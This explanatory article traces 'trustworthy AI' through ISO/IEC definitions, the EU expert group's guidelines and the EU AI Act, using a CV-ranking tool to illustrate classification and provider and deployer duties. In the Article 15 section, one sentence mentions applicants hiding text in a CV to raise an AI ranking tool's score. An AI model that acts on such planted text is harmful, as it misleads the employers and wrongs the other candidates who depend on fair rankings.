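# Trustworthy AI in ISO standards and EU law: how ethical principles become requirements, tests and duties

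## What do "trustworthy AI", a standard and a regulation mean?

Governments, companies and standards bodies use "trustworthy AI" to mean artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. Such a system should work reliably, treat people fairly and protect their personal data, and somebody should answer for it when it goes wrong. These aims are not binding in themselves, and two people who endorse all of them can still disagree about whether a particular system meets them. Two sets of institutions do the most to make these aims specific or binding. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish voluntary technical standards for use anywhere in the world. The European Union makes binding law, above all the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

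The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest rules for permitted uses cover "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. EU legislators postponed these rules in July 2026, and they do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, they take effect in December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes software that sorts CVs for recruiters among the high-risk uses, and this product is ordinary enough to try the definitions on.

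### Two definitions

Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, traces the European definition of trustworthy AI to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the Commission set up in June 2018. The panel's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019) define AI as trustworthy when it is lawful (it respects the applicable laws), ethical (it respects ethical principles and values) and robust, both technically and in its social environment. The panel then broke this definition down into seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability. According to the summary in a British catalogue, the AI Standards Hub's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, each of the three qualities is necessary but not sufficient on its own, and society should try to align them where they conflict in practice.

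ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology in general, gives a shorter, international definition of trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Verifying means measuring, or demonstrating with objective evidence. The term can apply to a product, a service, a set of data or a whole organisation. The vocabulary lists fifteen sample characteristics, including accuracy, privacy, robustness, safety and transparency. Lawfulness and fairness are not among them, but the list is open and the relevant characteristics vary with the context. An advisory group of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two organisations' joint committee for information technology, arrived at the definition by collecting contributions and identifying what they had in common, which may explain why it commits anyone to so little.

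Suppose a firm sells CV-sorting software to an employer who wants new recruits to resemble existing staff who have done well. The firm finds that the software's choices match the employer's past decisions in 90% of cases, and gives the employer the figures. The software does what the employer expected, and the employer can check this. But the past recruits were mostly men, and the software has learned to score women lower, which is discrimination under EU law. The system therefore fails the European definition, which requires trustworthy AI to be lawful, but meets the ISO/IEC definition if the employer is the stakeholder whose expectations count.

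A defender of the international wording would answer that applicants and the state are stakeholders too, and that they expect software to obey the law. That is fair, but the dispute then becomes whose expectations prevail when the employer's conflict with the applicants'.

A product could also meet the European panel's definition but not the ISO/IEC one. A rival firm's software might treat women and men alike, but if the firm has kept no test results, nobody can verify that. The software could be lawful, ethical and robust and still fall outside the ISO/IEC definition. The two definitions are closer in this case, though, because the European panel counted auditability as part of accountability.

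The AI Act's stated purpose includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI", according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended it. But "trustworthy" is not among the sixty-eight terms that legislators defined in 2024, which are listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A company that complies with the Act has shown that it met certain legal duties, and those duties cover ethics only as far as legislators wrote it into them.

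### Principle, standard, contract, law

The expert group's call to avoid unfair bias is a principle. It sets a general aim, and a company that ignores it breaks no rule. A company can also claim to follow it with little risk of contradiction, because the principle doesn't define a breach.

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out an agreed way of doing something, in enough detail that different people can do it the same way. An example is ISO/IEC TS 12791, which covers the treatment of unwanted bias in machine learning. Following it is voluntary. This often confuses new readers, because standards are full of "requirements" and the word "shall". A requirement in a standard is a condition for claiming to follow that standard, and by itself creates no other obligation.

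A contract can make a standard binding. For example, an employer may refuse to buy hiring software unless the vendor holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A vendor who signs on those terms has to keep the certificate or risk losing the contract and paying damages. But the vendor owes this duty only to the employer. A rejected applicant normally cannot enforce it, and nobody else will if the employer loses interest.

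Law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and public authorities enforce it. EU legislation takes two main forms, directives and regulations. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own national law. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies in every member state as it stands.

EU law also has a hybrid, the harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following it is voluntary, but once the Commission has listed it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

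### What a standard can be about

Standards for AI differ in what they describe, and so in what a company proves by meeting them.

| Subject of the standard | What it sets out | An AI example | What meeting it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation | Policies, responsibilities and reviews | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | The company has procedures and follows them |
| A product | What the system itself must do or contain | prEN 18229-1, a European draft on logging | This system has the feature |
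| A test method | How to measure a property | ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks | The result is one that others can reproduce |

The differences matter most to a buyer. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on a vendor's website is evidence about how the vendor runs its business, but the CV software may still be inaccurate. Test methods are also limited, because many contain no pass mark. Two laboratories that follow the same method should get the same error rate, but someone else, such as a legislator, a customer or the committee behind a product standard, has to decide what rate is too high.

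Some documents fit none of the rows. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists, for example, a vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989), a standard for firms that audit AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42006) and one on the competence of professional AI ethicists (EN 18274). In document names, "EN" marks a European standard, "prEN" a draft of one, and "TR" a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements.

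### Who writes the standards and who enforces the law

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, one for each country, which send experts to the technical committees. SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, handles AI standards. According to Portail Qualité, SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was preparing 48 more.

Europe has a parallel committee on AI, JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, set it up jointly in June 2021. Its primary purpose, under its terms of reference, is to support EU legislation, policies, principles and values, a task that SC 42 does not have. It had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was working on 35. The European Commission describes its members as experts from industry, society and academia, who apply through their national bodies. Consumers are also represented. CEN-CENELEC's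 *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC, a European consumer body, with contributing to that standard from the beginning.

SC 42 and JTC 21 overlap, and Luxembourg's national AI commission, with 28 delegates, follows both. An agreement between CEN and ISO lets the Europeans adopt an international standard in full, but they do so only where it fits the law. ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit because its aims and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so the European Commission asked for a new standard.

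The Commission proposes EU laws, requests the standards that support them, reviews the finished texts and decides whether to list them. Its officials attend JTC 21 meetings as counsellors and observers but do not draft the standards. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

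The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, and any mention of the Office in it legally means the Commission. The member states do much of the enforcement. Each has a market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the independent organisations that may assess products before sale. An approved organisation is called a notified body.

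### The toy and the CE mark

The AI Act borrows its method from European product-safety law. Toy safety is a simple example. Under EU law, a toy for children under three, and any part that comes off it, must be too large for a child to swallow or inhale. Lawyers call a rule of this type, which sets the required result without the technical details, an essential requirement. The European toy standard, EN 71, supplies those details. In one of its tests, a part fails if it fits inside a small cylinder about as wide as a young child's throat.

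The manufacturer runs the test, files the results, signs a declaration that the toy conforms to the law and prints the letters CE on it. Where harmonised standards cover all the toy's hazards, the manufacturer can do this without an outside assessor. Inspectors may later take the toy from a shop, ask for the file and order the product's withdrawal. The CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement, for which the manufacturer is liable, though shoppers sometimes mistake it for official approval.

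High-risk AI follows the same sequence. In its request for standards, the European Commission treats Articles 9 to 15 of the Act as the essential requirements. CEN and CENELEC supply the technical detail in standards. The company then carries out a conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements), in some cases with a notified body, and affixes the CE mark. Most of the standards are not yet listed. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that EN 18286, on quality management systems, became the first listed standard on 14 October 2026. The European Parliament counted no others that month.

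The method now has to protect an unusually wide range of things. Toy law covers injury and illness, while the AI Act also covers fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Its definition of a "serious incident" lists a breach of EU obligations protecting those rights alongside death and damage to property.

If the CV software shortlists 30% of the men and 24% of the women, no test like the cylinder used for toys can determine whether the difference is unlawful. That depends on the reasons for the difference and on whether the employer can justify them, which courts usually assess afterwards, case by case. Biased hiring software also harms applicants who never chose it and may not know it exists, whereas a dangerous toy hurts the child who plays with it. The fault may not lie in the product either, since the European Parliament and Council acknowledged in 2026 that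 harmful bias can also result from what users do with a high-risk system.

A committee can still specify many requirements for AI much as it would for a toy, such as which events a system must log or what the instructions must contain. The method works well for these requirements but is much less suited to deciding how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

### Provider and deployer

The Act separates two roles because harm can come from how a system is made or how it is used. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, for payment or free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the hiring example, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

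One organisation can be both a provider and a deployer. A bank that commissions a credit-scoring system and runs it in-house under its own name is both, even though it doesn't sell the system, because the Act counts supply for one's own use as putting into service. Public authorities can hold either role. The Act also covers importers, distributors and other go-betweens, whose positions *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps. The Act calls all these parties "operators", a term that does not include the job applicant.

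### From principle to check

For any of the aims of trustworthy AI, the route from good intention to something an outsider can examine has the same six links. For bias in the CV software they look like this:

1. Principle: avoid unfair bias.
2. Legal duty: the provider must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias.
3. Standard: prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems, is the obvious candidate.
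4. Test: compare how often the software shortlists equally qualified women and men.
5. Record: keep the method and the results on file.
6. Check: assess conformity before sale, and let a market surveillance authority inspect the system afterwards.

Only the third link is missing today, because JTC 21 is still drafting prEN 18283. A provider preparing for December 2027 therefore has to choose its own measure of bias and be ready to defend that choice.

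## Why were ethics principles not enough, and how did they become law?

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of sets of ethics principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them, 88% released after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 between them, and no African or South American country produced any.

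The researchers sorted the contents of the 84 documents under eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14 and solidarity in 6.

These counts make the documents look more alike than they were. The heading "justice and fairness" covered documents about biased data, the right to appeal a decision and sharing AI's economic benefits. Under transparency, some authors wanted developers to disclose source code, others the limits of a system or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while companies proposed most of the technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the documents diverged on what each principle means, why it matters, whom and what it applies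 to, and how to implement it. Some of the advice also conflicts. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, for example, but they are hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

Few guideline writers seem to have considered who would check whether the principles were followed. In a smaller comparison, *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) counted 17 guidelines that covered privacy and 17 that covered fairness, but only 4 that mentioned certification for AI products.

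### The comparison with medicine

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued, by comparison with medicine, that lists of ethical principles would change little. The EU's expert group had just adopted four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) that closely resemble the classic four of medical ethics. Mittelstadt wrote that medicine's principles have had real influence because the profession also has common aims, settled norms, proven methods for applying principles and ways of holding people to account, all of which AI development lacks.

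Mittelstadt argues that doctor and patient share an aim, since both want the patient to get well, and that doctors have a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI companies owe that duty to their shareholders. He concedes that hospitals have budgets and that private firms develop many drugs, but replies that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding patients' health. The reply is reasonable, though it means that much of the protection he credits to shared aims comes from regulation. A better reason to accept this part of his argument is that a patient is usually both the doctor's client and the person who suffers from a mistake. With CV-sorting software, the client is the employer, and the person who suffers is an applicant whom the vendor never meets. A good relationship between vendor and employer therefore doesn't protect the applicant.

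The argument from professional history is weaker. Medicine has had the Hippocratic Oath since antiquity, but that long tradition did not prevent the terrible failures behind two of its most important modern texts. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 was a response to abuses that included the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. A young field can also acquire norms, as AI has to some extent. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that since 2023 companies have increasingly created specialist roles and routines for work that individual enthusiasts used to improvise. Mittelstadt's point about how developers work is harder to answer, because time does not fix the problem. Developers work in large teams, may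 never see whom their choices hurt, and can rarely trace a fault to one person.

His third contrast concerns method. Two companies can sincerely accept fairness as a principle and still derive incompatible requirements from it, so each requirement needs its own justification. Hospitals have ethics committees and precedents for this, whereas in 2019 researchers had tried methods for building values into software mostly in universities. Companies now have far more methods, including toolkits and in-house procedures for fairness testing, but it is less clear whether they work. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 relied on interviews and two ran controlled experiments.

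Software engineers are less accountable than doctors. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, but a software engineer needs no licence in most countries and can keep working after being expelled from a professional association. Mittelstadt thought stronger legal and professional mechanisms unlikely in the near term. He was right about the profession, which still has no general licence, but the European Commission proposed the AI Act less than two years later. He had suggested licensing developers of high-risk AI. The EU put the duties on companies instead, which fits his recommendation to focus less on unethical individuals and more on unethical organisations.

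The conflict of interests and, until the Act, the lack of accountability are the two steps of the four that hold up well. The other two describe a field that was young in 2019. Even if all four are accepted, the argument shows only that principles are insufficient, and medicine's principles don't guarantee ethical medicine either. Experiments are needed to test whether principles have any effect without enforcement.

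### What codes and policies change

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. Participants then chose what they would do in 11 situations, such as deciding how much user data to collect. About half, selected at random, saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

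The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In one, a developer could keep working at home by downloading sensitive data to a personal drive. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to download the data, as did six of the 56 who had not.

McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment recorded only what people said they would do, and that a larger sample might have revealed an effect. The design also limits the result. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured what a code adds to a general reminder. The result is good evidence against relying on simply handing people a code, but it isn't evidence about codes that an employer teaches and enforces.

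The researchers also found that 19 of the students mentioned Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat pollution tests. None of the 19 was willing to write test-cheating software in a similar situation, and the other students were significantly more willing to do so. Vivid cases may therefore work better than codes of ethics. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already be more careful.

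Research on corporate codes outside computing is mixed. McNamara's team and Mittelstadt even cite the same 1996 study, by McCabe, Trevino and Butterfield, for opposite conclusions. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, better supports Mittelstadt. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

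Company disclosures show a similar gap between statement and practice. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, covers the public disclosures of 2,972 companies. Of these, 43.7% say they have an AI strategy, but only 13% say they align it with a formal governance framework, and 72% report no impact assessment of any kind. These figures reflect only what companies publish, and they may do more.

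Companies keep promises to a government somewhat better, at least when they are among those with the most at stake. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study, scored companies on public evidence that they had kept promises made to the US government from 2023. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises, and many were too vague to tell what would count as keeping them.

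Managers say that law influences them more than ethics principles do. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey for Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 60% of organisations named the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as an influence on their responsible-AI decisions. The AI Act came next with 43%, although its high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply, and ISO/IEC 42001 had 36%. The share naming the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 21% to 16% in a year. Over the same period, the share of organisations with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. These figures are managers' own accounts, and they don't show whether organisations obey the laws they name.

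The practitioner studies also support this, though a legal duty, like a principle, can be written into a policy without being carried out. European developers often trace their awareness of ethical issues to the GDPR, and privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. But in finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied, Deng and colleagues found that companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave anyone the expertise or support to do it.

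Developers now write instructions for AI coding agents as well as for colleagues, which raises the ACM question again. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 instruction files from the code-sharing site GitHub and found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of them. Most of these statements were about the people working on the software rather than the public who would use it. Whether the agents follow them has not been tested.

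### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The EU's expert group published a draft of its guidelines in December 2018, which drew more than 500 comments, according to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*. The final version appeared on 8 April 2019. It moves from the abstract to the concrete, starting with a definition of trustworthy AI, followed by the four principles, seven requirements and a list of questions an organisation can use to assess its own system.

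The group tried the questions out in the second half of 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, and the exercise included questionnaires and fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The pilot collected users' views of the list but did not measure whether their systems improved. The revised list, AI HLEG's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), came out in July 2020. It is explicitly for self-evaluation, so a vendor of CV software could answer every question, discover a serious problem and show nobody the answers.

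Meanwhile the Commission had begun to prepare legislation. Its White Paper of February 2020 disappointed members of its own expert group, and two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened. But in April 2021 the Commission proposed a regulation, and in the explanatory memorandum it traced the requirements for high-risk systems to the group's guidelines and their pilot. In 2023 the European Parliament tried to add an article asking everyone who develops or uses AI to make their best efforts to follow six general principles, taken almost word for word from the group's list. The final Act of 2024 has no such article, but it mentions the principles in a recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a law but creates no duties) and describes them there as non-binding.

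The requirements themselves had more influence on the Act. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) calls the guidelines the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness, and a comparison of the two texts mostly supports this.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main articles of the AI Act | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, 26 | Binding for high-risk systems |
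| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Binding for high-risk systems |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Data governance binding; privacy left mainly to the GDPR |
| Transparency | 11–13, 50, 86 | Binding, but much of the information goes to deployers and authorities, not the public |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 16, 27 | Narrowed to checks for bias, accessibility and, for some deployers, an impact assessment |
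| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 | Mainly voluntary |
| Accountability | 17, 43, 72, 73, 85, 99 | Binding on procedures, records and penalties; weaker on redress |

The largest loss is in scope, because the guidelines addressed all AI, while most of these articles apply only to high-risk systems. Article 50, which requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, is an exception.

The Act also narrowed the substance of the fairness principle. The group wanted systems to avoid unfair bias and to involve the people they affect. The Act requires providers to examine their data for bias, but it has no general rule that a system's results must be fair, and it leaves discrimination in those results to existing equality law. Article 27 requires public bodies and some others to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, but this duty does not cover an ordinary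 private employer who buys CV software.

Societal and environmental well-being is the requirement that remained mostly voluntary. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct on environmental sustainability, inclusive design and the expert group's guidelines. A few related duties elsewhere are binding. For instance, providers of general-purpose models must document energy use, and serious harm to the environment counts as a reportable incident. Sustainability was also rare in the ethics documents, so legislators were not ignoring a consensus.

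### The charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, sat on the expert group and was one of its harshest critics. In slides for a March 2019 event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and complained that they no longer contained any non-negotiable red lines. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* recounts that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the online retailer Zalando, to draft those red lines. After several workshops they had a list of things that nobody in Europe should do with AI, but the group did not adopt it as such.

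When the guidelines came out, Metzinger, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, accused industry of cultivating ethical debate to buy time, distract the public and put off effective regulation. He also thought trustworthy AI was conceptual nonsense, since only people can be trustworthy. Yet in the same article he called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, and in 2021 he told the magazine Forschung & Lehre that the basic European idea was exactly right; he objected to what companies could do with a voluntary text.

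Defenders of the guidelines can point out that the requirements companies tried out in 2019 became the core of a bill in 2021 and of binding law in 2024. Other participants had wanted this outcome. The digital-rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was also a member of the group, supported the guidelines in *Laying down the law on AI* but insisted that they could only be a first step.

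Metzinger's 2019 article named three red lines for AI: lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. The Act bans social scoring, but it exempts military systems altogether and has no general ban on AI beyond human understanding or control.

His argument about delay is stronger. The duties for listed high-risk uses will apply from December 2027, more than eight and a half years after the guidelines. Some of that time is simply how long EU legislation and standards take, and the order of events doesn't show whether a law would have come sooner without the guidelines. But "ethics washing" means using ethics as a substitute for law, and the EU's guidelines turned out to be an early draft of its law.

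### Trustworthy, or acceptably risky?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object that the Act treats a system as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. Experts and officials can judge risk, but trust belongs to the people affected. Research on public services suggests that trust depends on much more than risk, including what people think of the institution using the system. People may therefore distrust a system that complies fully, or trust one more than it deserves. The authors conclude that the EU is overselling what its law can do.

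Lawyers had noticed the shift earlier. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022), a paper on the Commission's proposal, observed that trustworthiness had become a matter of managing risk, and that the law would now decide what it means, rather than personal or professional opinion.

Legislators cannot make people trust a machine, and it would be worrying if they tried. They can reasonably aim for systems that deserve trust and let people make up their own minds. That still leaves open who decides whether a risk is acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that the Commission's proposed requirement for providers to reduce risk as far as possible is unworkable, and prefers a standard of reasonableness for deciding which risks are acceptable. But it warns that these decisions depend on social and cultural judgement, and that they will not make AI more trustworthy unless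 the people who make them have legitimacy.

Under Article 9 of the final Act, the provider is the first to judge which risks are acceptable. A company selling CV software, for example, decides how much risk of wrongly rejecting an applicant is acceptable, and no notified body has to review that decision before the software goes on sale.

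## What does the EU AI Act require of a high-risk system?

The AI Act bans a few practices, regulates high-risk systems heavily, requires some systems to be disclosed as AI, and places few requirements on the rest. Most AI is not high-risk, and a company that sells CV software has to assess the software's risks under Article 9 only if the software counts as high-risk.

### The four tiers

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as it now stands, lists ten prohibited practices, eight of which date from 2024. Those eight include social scoring, manipulating people into harmful decisions, exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work or in schools. Several bans have exceptions. For example,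 police may use live facial recognition in public places to look for a missing person, but they normally need permission first from a judge or another independent authority.

Legislators added two bans in July 2026, after apps that "undress" people in photographs spread. One covers AI that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and the other covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the bans if its system is meant to make such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The mere possibility that someone could misuse a general image generator is not enough. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to make such material.

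Transparency duties, which help people recognise when they are dealing with AI, have applied since 2 August 2026. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission issued guidance on them only thirteen days before that date. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must also mark the output as artificial. These duties can apply in addition to those for high-risk systems, so a hiring tool that interviews candidates by chat would be subject to both.

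The European Parliament describes all other systems, such as spam filters, as carrying minimal or no risk and as unregulated, although every provider and deployer has a mild duty to promote its staff's understanding of AI. General-purpose models have their own rules.

### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one. This applies only if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans, for instance, is usually a medical device itself. Since July 2026, a component that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that shortens the wait for a lift is therefore not a safety component if a fault in it cannot hurt anyone.

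A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count. For example, the list includes software that scores a person's creditworthiness, but not software that scores only companies. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed. It cannot add a ninth area, so covering a dangerous use outside the eight may require a new law.

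Classification on both routes depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives the provider considerable control over how its system is classified. The European Commission tries to limit that control in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertising promotes them.

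Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list because they pose no significant risk. The provider has to show that the system does at least one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
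- It prepares the ground for an assessment.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a provider that claims the exemption must record which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database. Legislators shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept the database because they considered it crucial for public accountability.

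### Classifying a tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose the CV software, which has learned from past hires, scores each new application from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter then decides whom to invite.

It is an AI system under the Act because it infers from data how to produce its scores. A spreadsheet that adds up points using a formula a person wrote probably isn't one, even if the formula is just as unfair.

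The tool does nothing on the list of banned practices. But if the vendor added a feature to detect nervousness from video interviews, that feature would violate the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, or come very close to doing so.

Annex III applies to the tool because the annex's employment section includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Annex I does not apply, since the tool is not part of a regulated product. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that scores, ranks or shortlists candidates, where the rankings are the main input to the decision.

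According to the European Commission, a recruitment tool can still be high-risk when a recruiter makes the decision, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* takes the same view of a tool that heavily influences which candidates advance, even if a recruiter remains formally responsible. This influence matters in practice because a recruiter with 400 applications and time to read 40 will probably never open number 350.

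The tool is high-risk however much it influences the recruiter, because it automatically evaluates people from their personal data, which is profiling. The vendor cannot avoid this by claiming the exemption on the ground that ranking only prepares for the recruiter's assessment.

A tool that only converts CVs into a common layout could probably use the exemption. But the vendor could not split the ranking tool into several harmless-looking modules and exempt each one. The Commission's draft treats modules, including AI agents that pass work to one another, as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person.

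An employer might also paste the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot instead of using a specialist vendor. If the chatbot's provider has clearly and consistently excluded such uses, the employer has arguably changed the chatbot's intended purpose, and under Article 25 would take on all the duties of a provider. If the provider has marketed the chatbot for any task and excluded nothing, the Commission would treat the chatbot itself as high-risk.

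Much of this rests on draft guidelines. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's newsletter *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). It will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Addleshaw Goddard, in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, expects national authorities to follow the guidelines anyway.

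### What the vendor must do

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the tool's life. The vendor has to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, act on them, and revise all this as evidence comes in from customers. It might find, for example, that the tool marks down people with career gaps, including those who took time off to look after a child. It must first try to remove the risk through design, perhaps by making the tool ignore gaps. It must then add controls for any remaining risk and give employers information and, where appropriate, training. The vendor must also test the tool against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand.

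Article 10 requires the data for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The vendor must examine the data for bias and state its assumptions about what the data measure. This last duty could be one of the most useful, because a vendor who has to write down an assumption may notice that it is doubtful. For example, a tool trained on past hires assumes that the people the employer chose were the best candidates.

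Article 11 requires the vendor to write technical documentation before the tool goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show how the tool meets each requirement, and authorities can ask for it for ten years after the tool enters the market. Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically while it runs, so that people can trace what happened. The Act specifies the contents of these logs only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, so the vendor must decide what to record about a ranking.

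Article 13 requires instructions that the employer can understand. They must give the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, "when appropriate", how well it works for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. The recruiter must be able to interpret a score, disregard it and stop the system, and must stay alert to the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A score of 71 with no indication of what produced it would make this oversight hard.

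Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no figures. An obvious attack on a ranking tool is for an applicant to hide text in a CV to raise the score.

Article 17 requires the vendor to have a quality management system, with written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects, including design, testing, data, incident reports and the responsibilities of managers and staff. Much of this system organises the work that the other articles require. If the vendor later has reason to think that the tool breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool.

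### What the employer must do

The employer, as deployer, has fewer duties under Article 26. It must use the tool according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It must make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor how the tool works, and keep the logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor and the authorities.

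The employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. For most applicants, this notice will be the only visible sign of the Act's requirements. Before using such a system on existing staff, the employer must inform them and their representatives. A public employer has further duties, including assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights and sending the results to a market surveillance authority.

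### How much the wording leaves open

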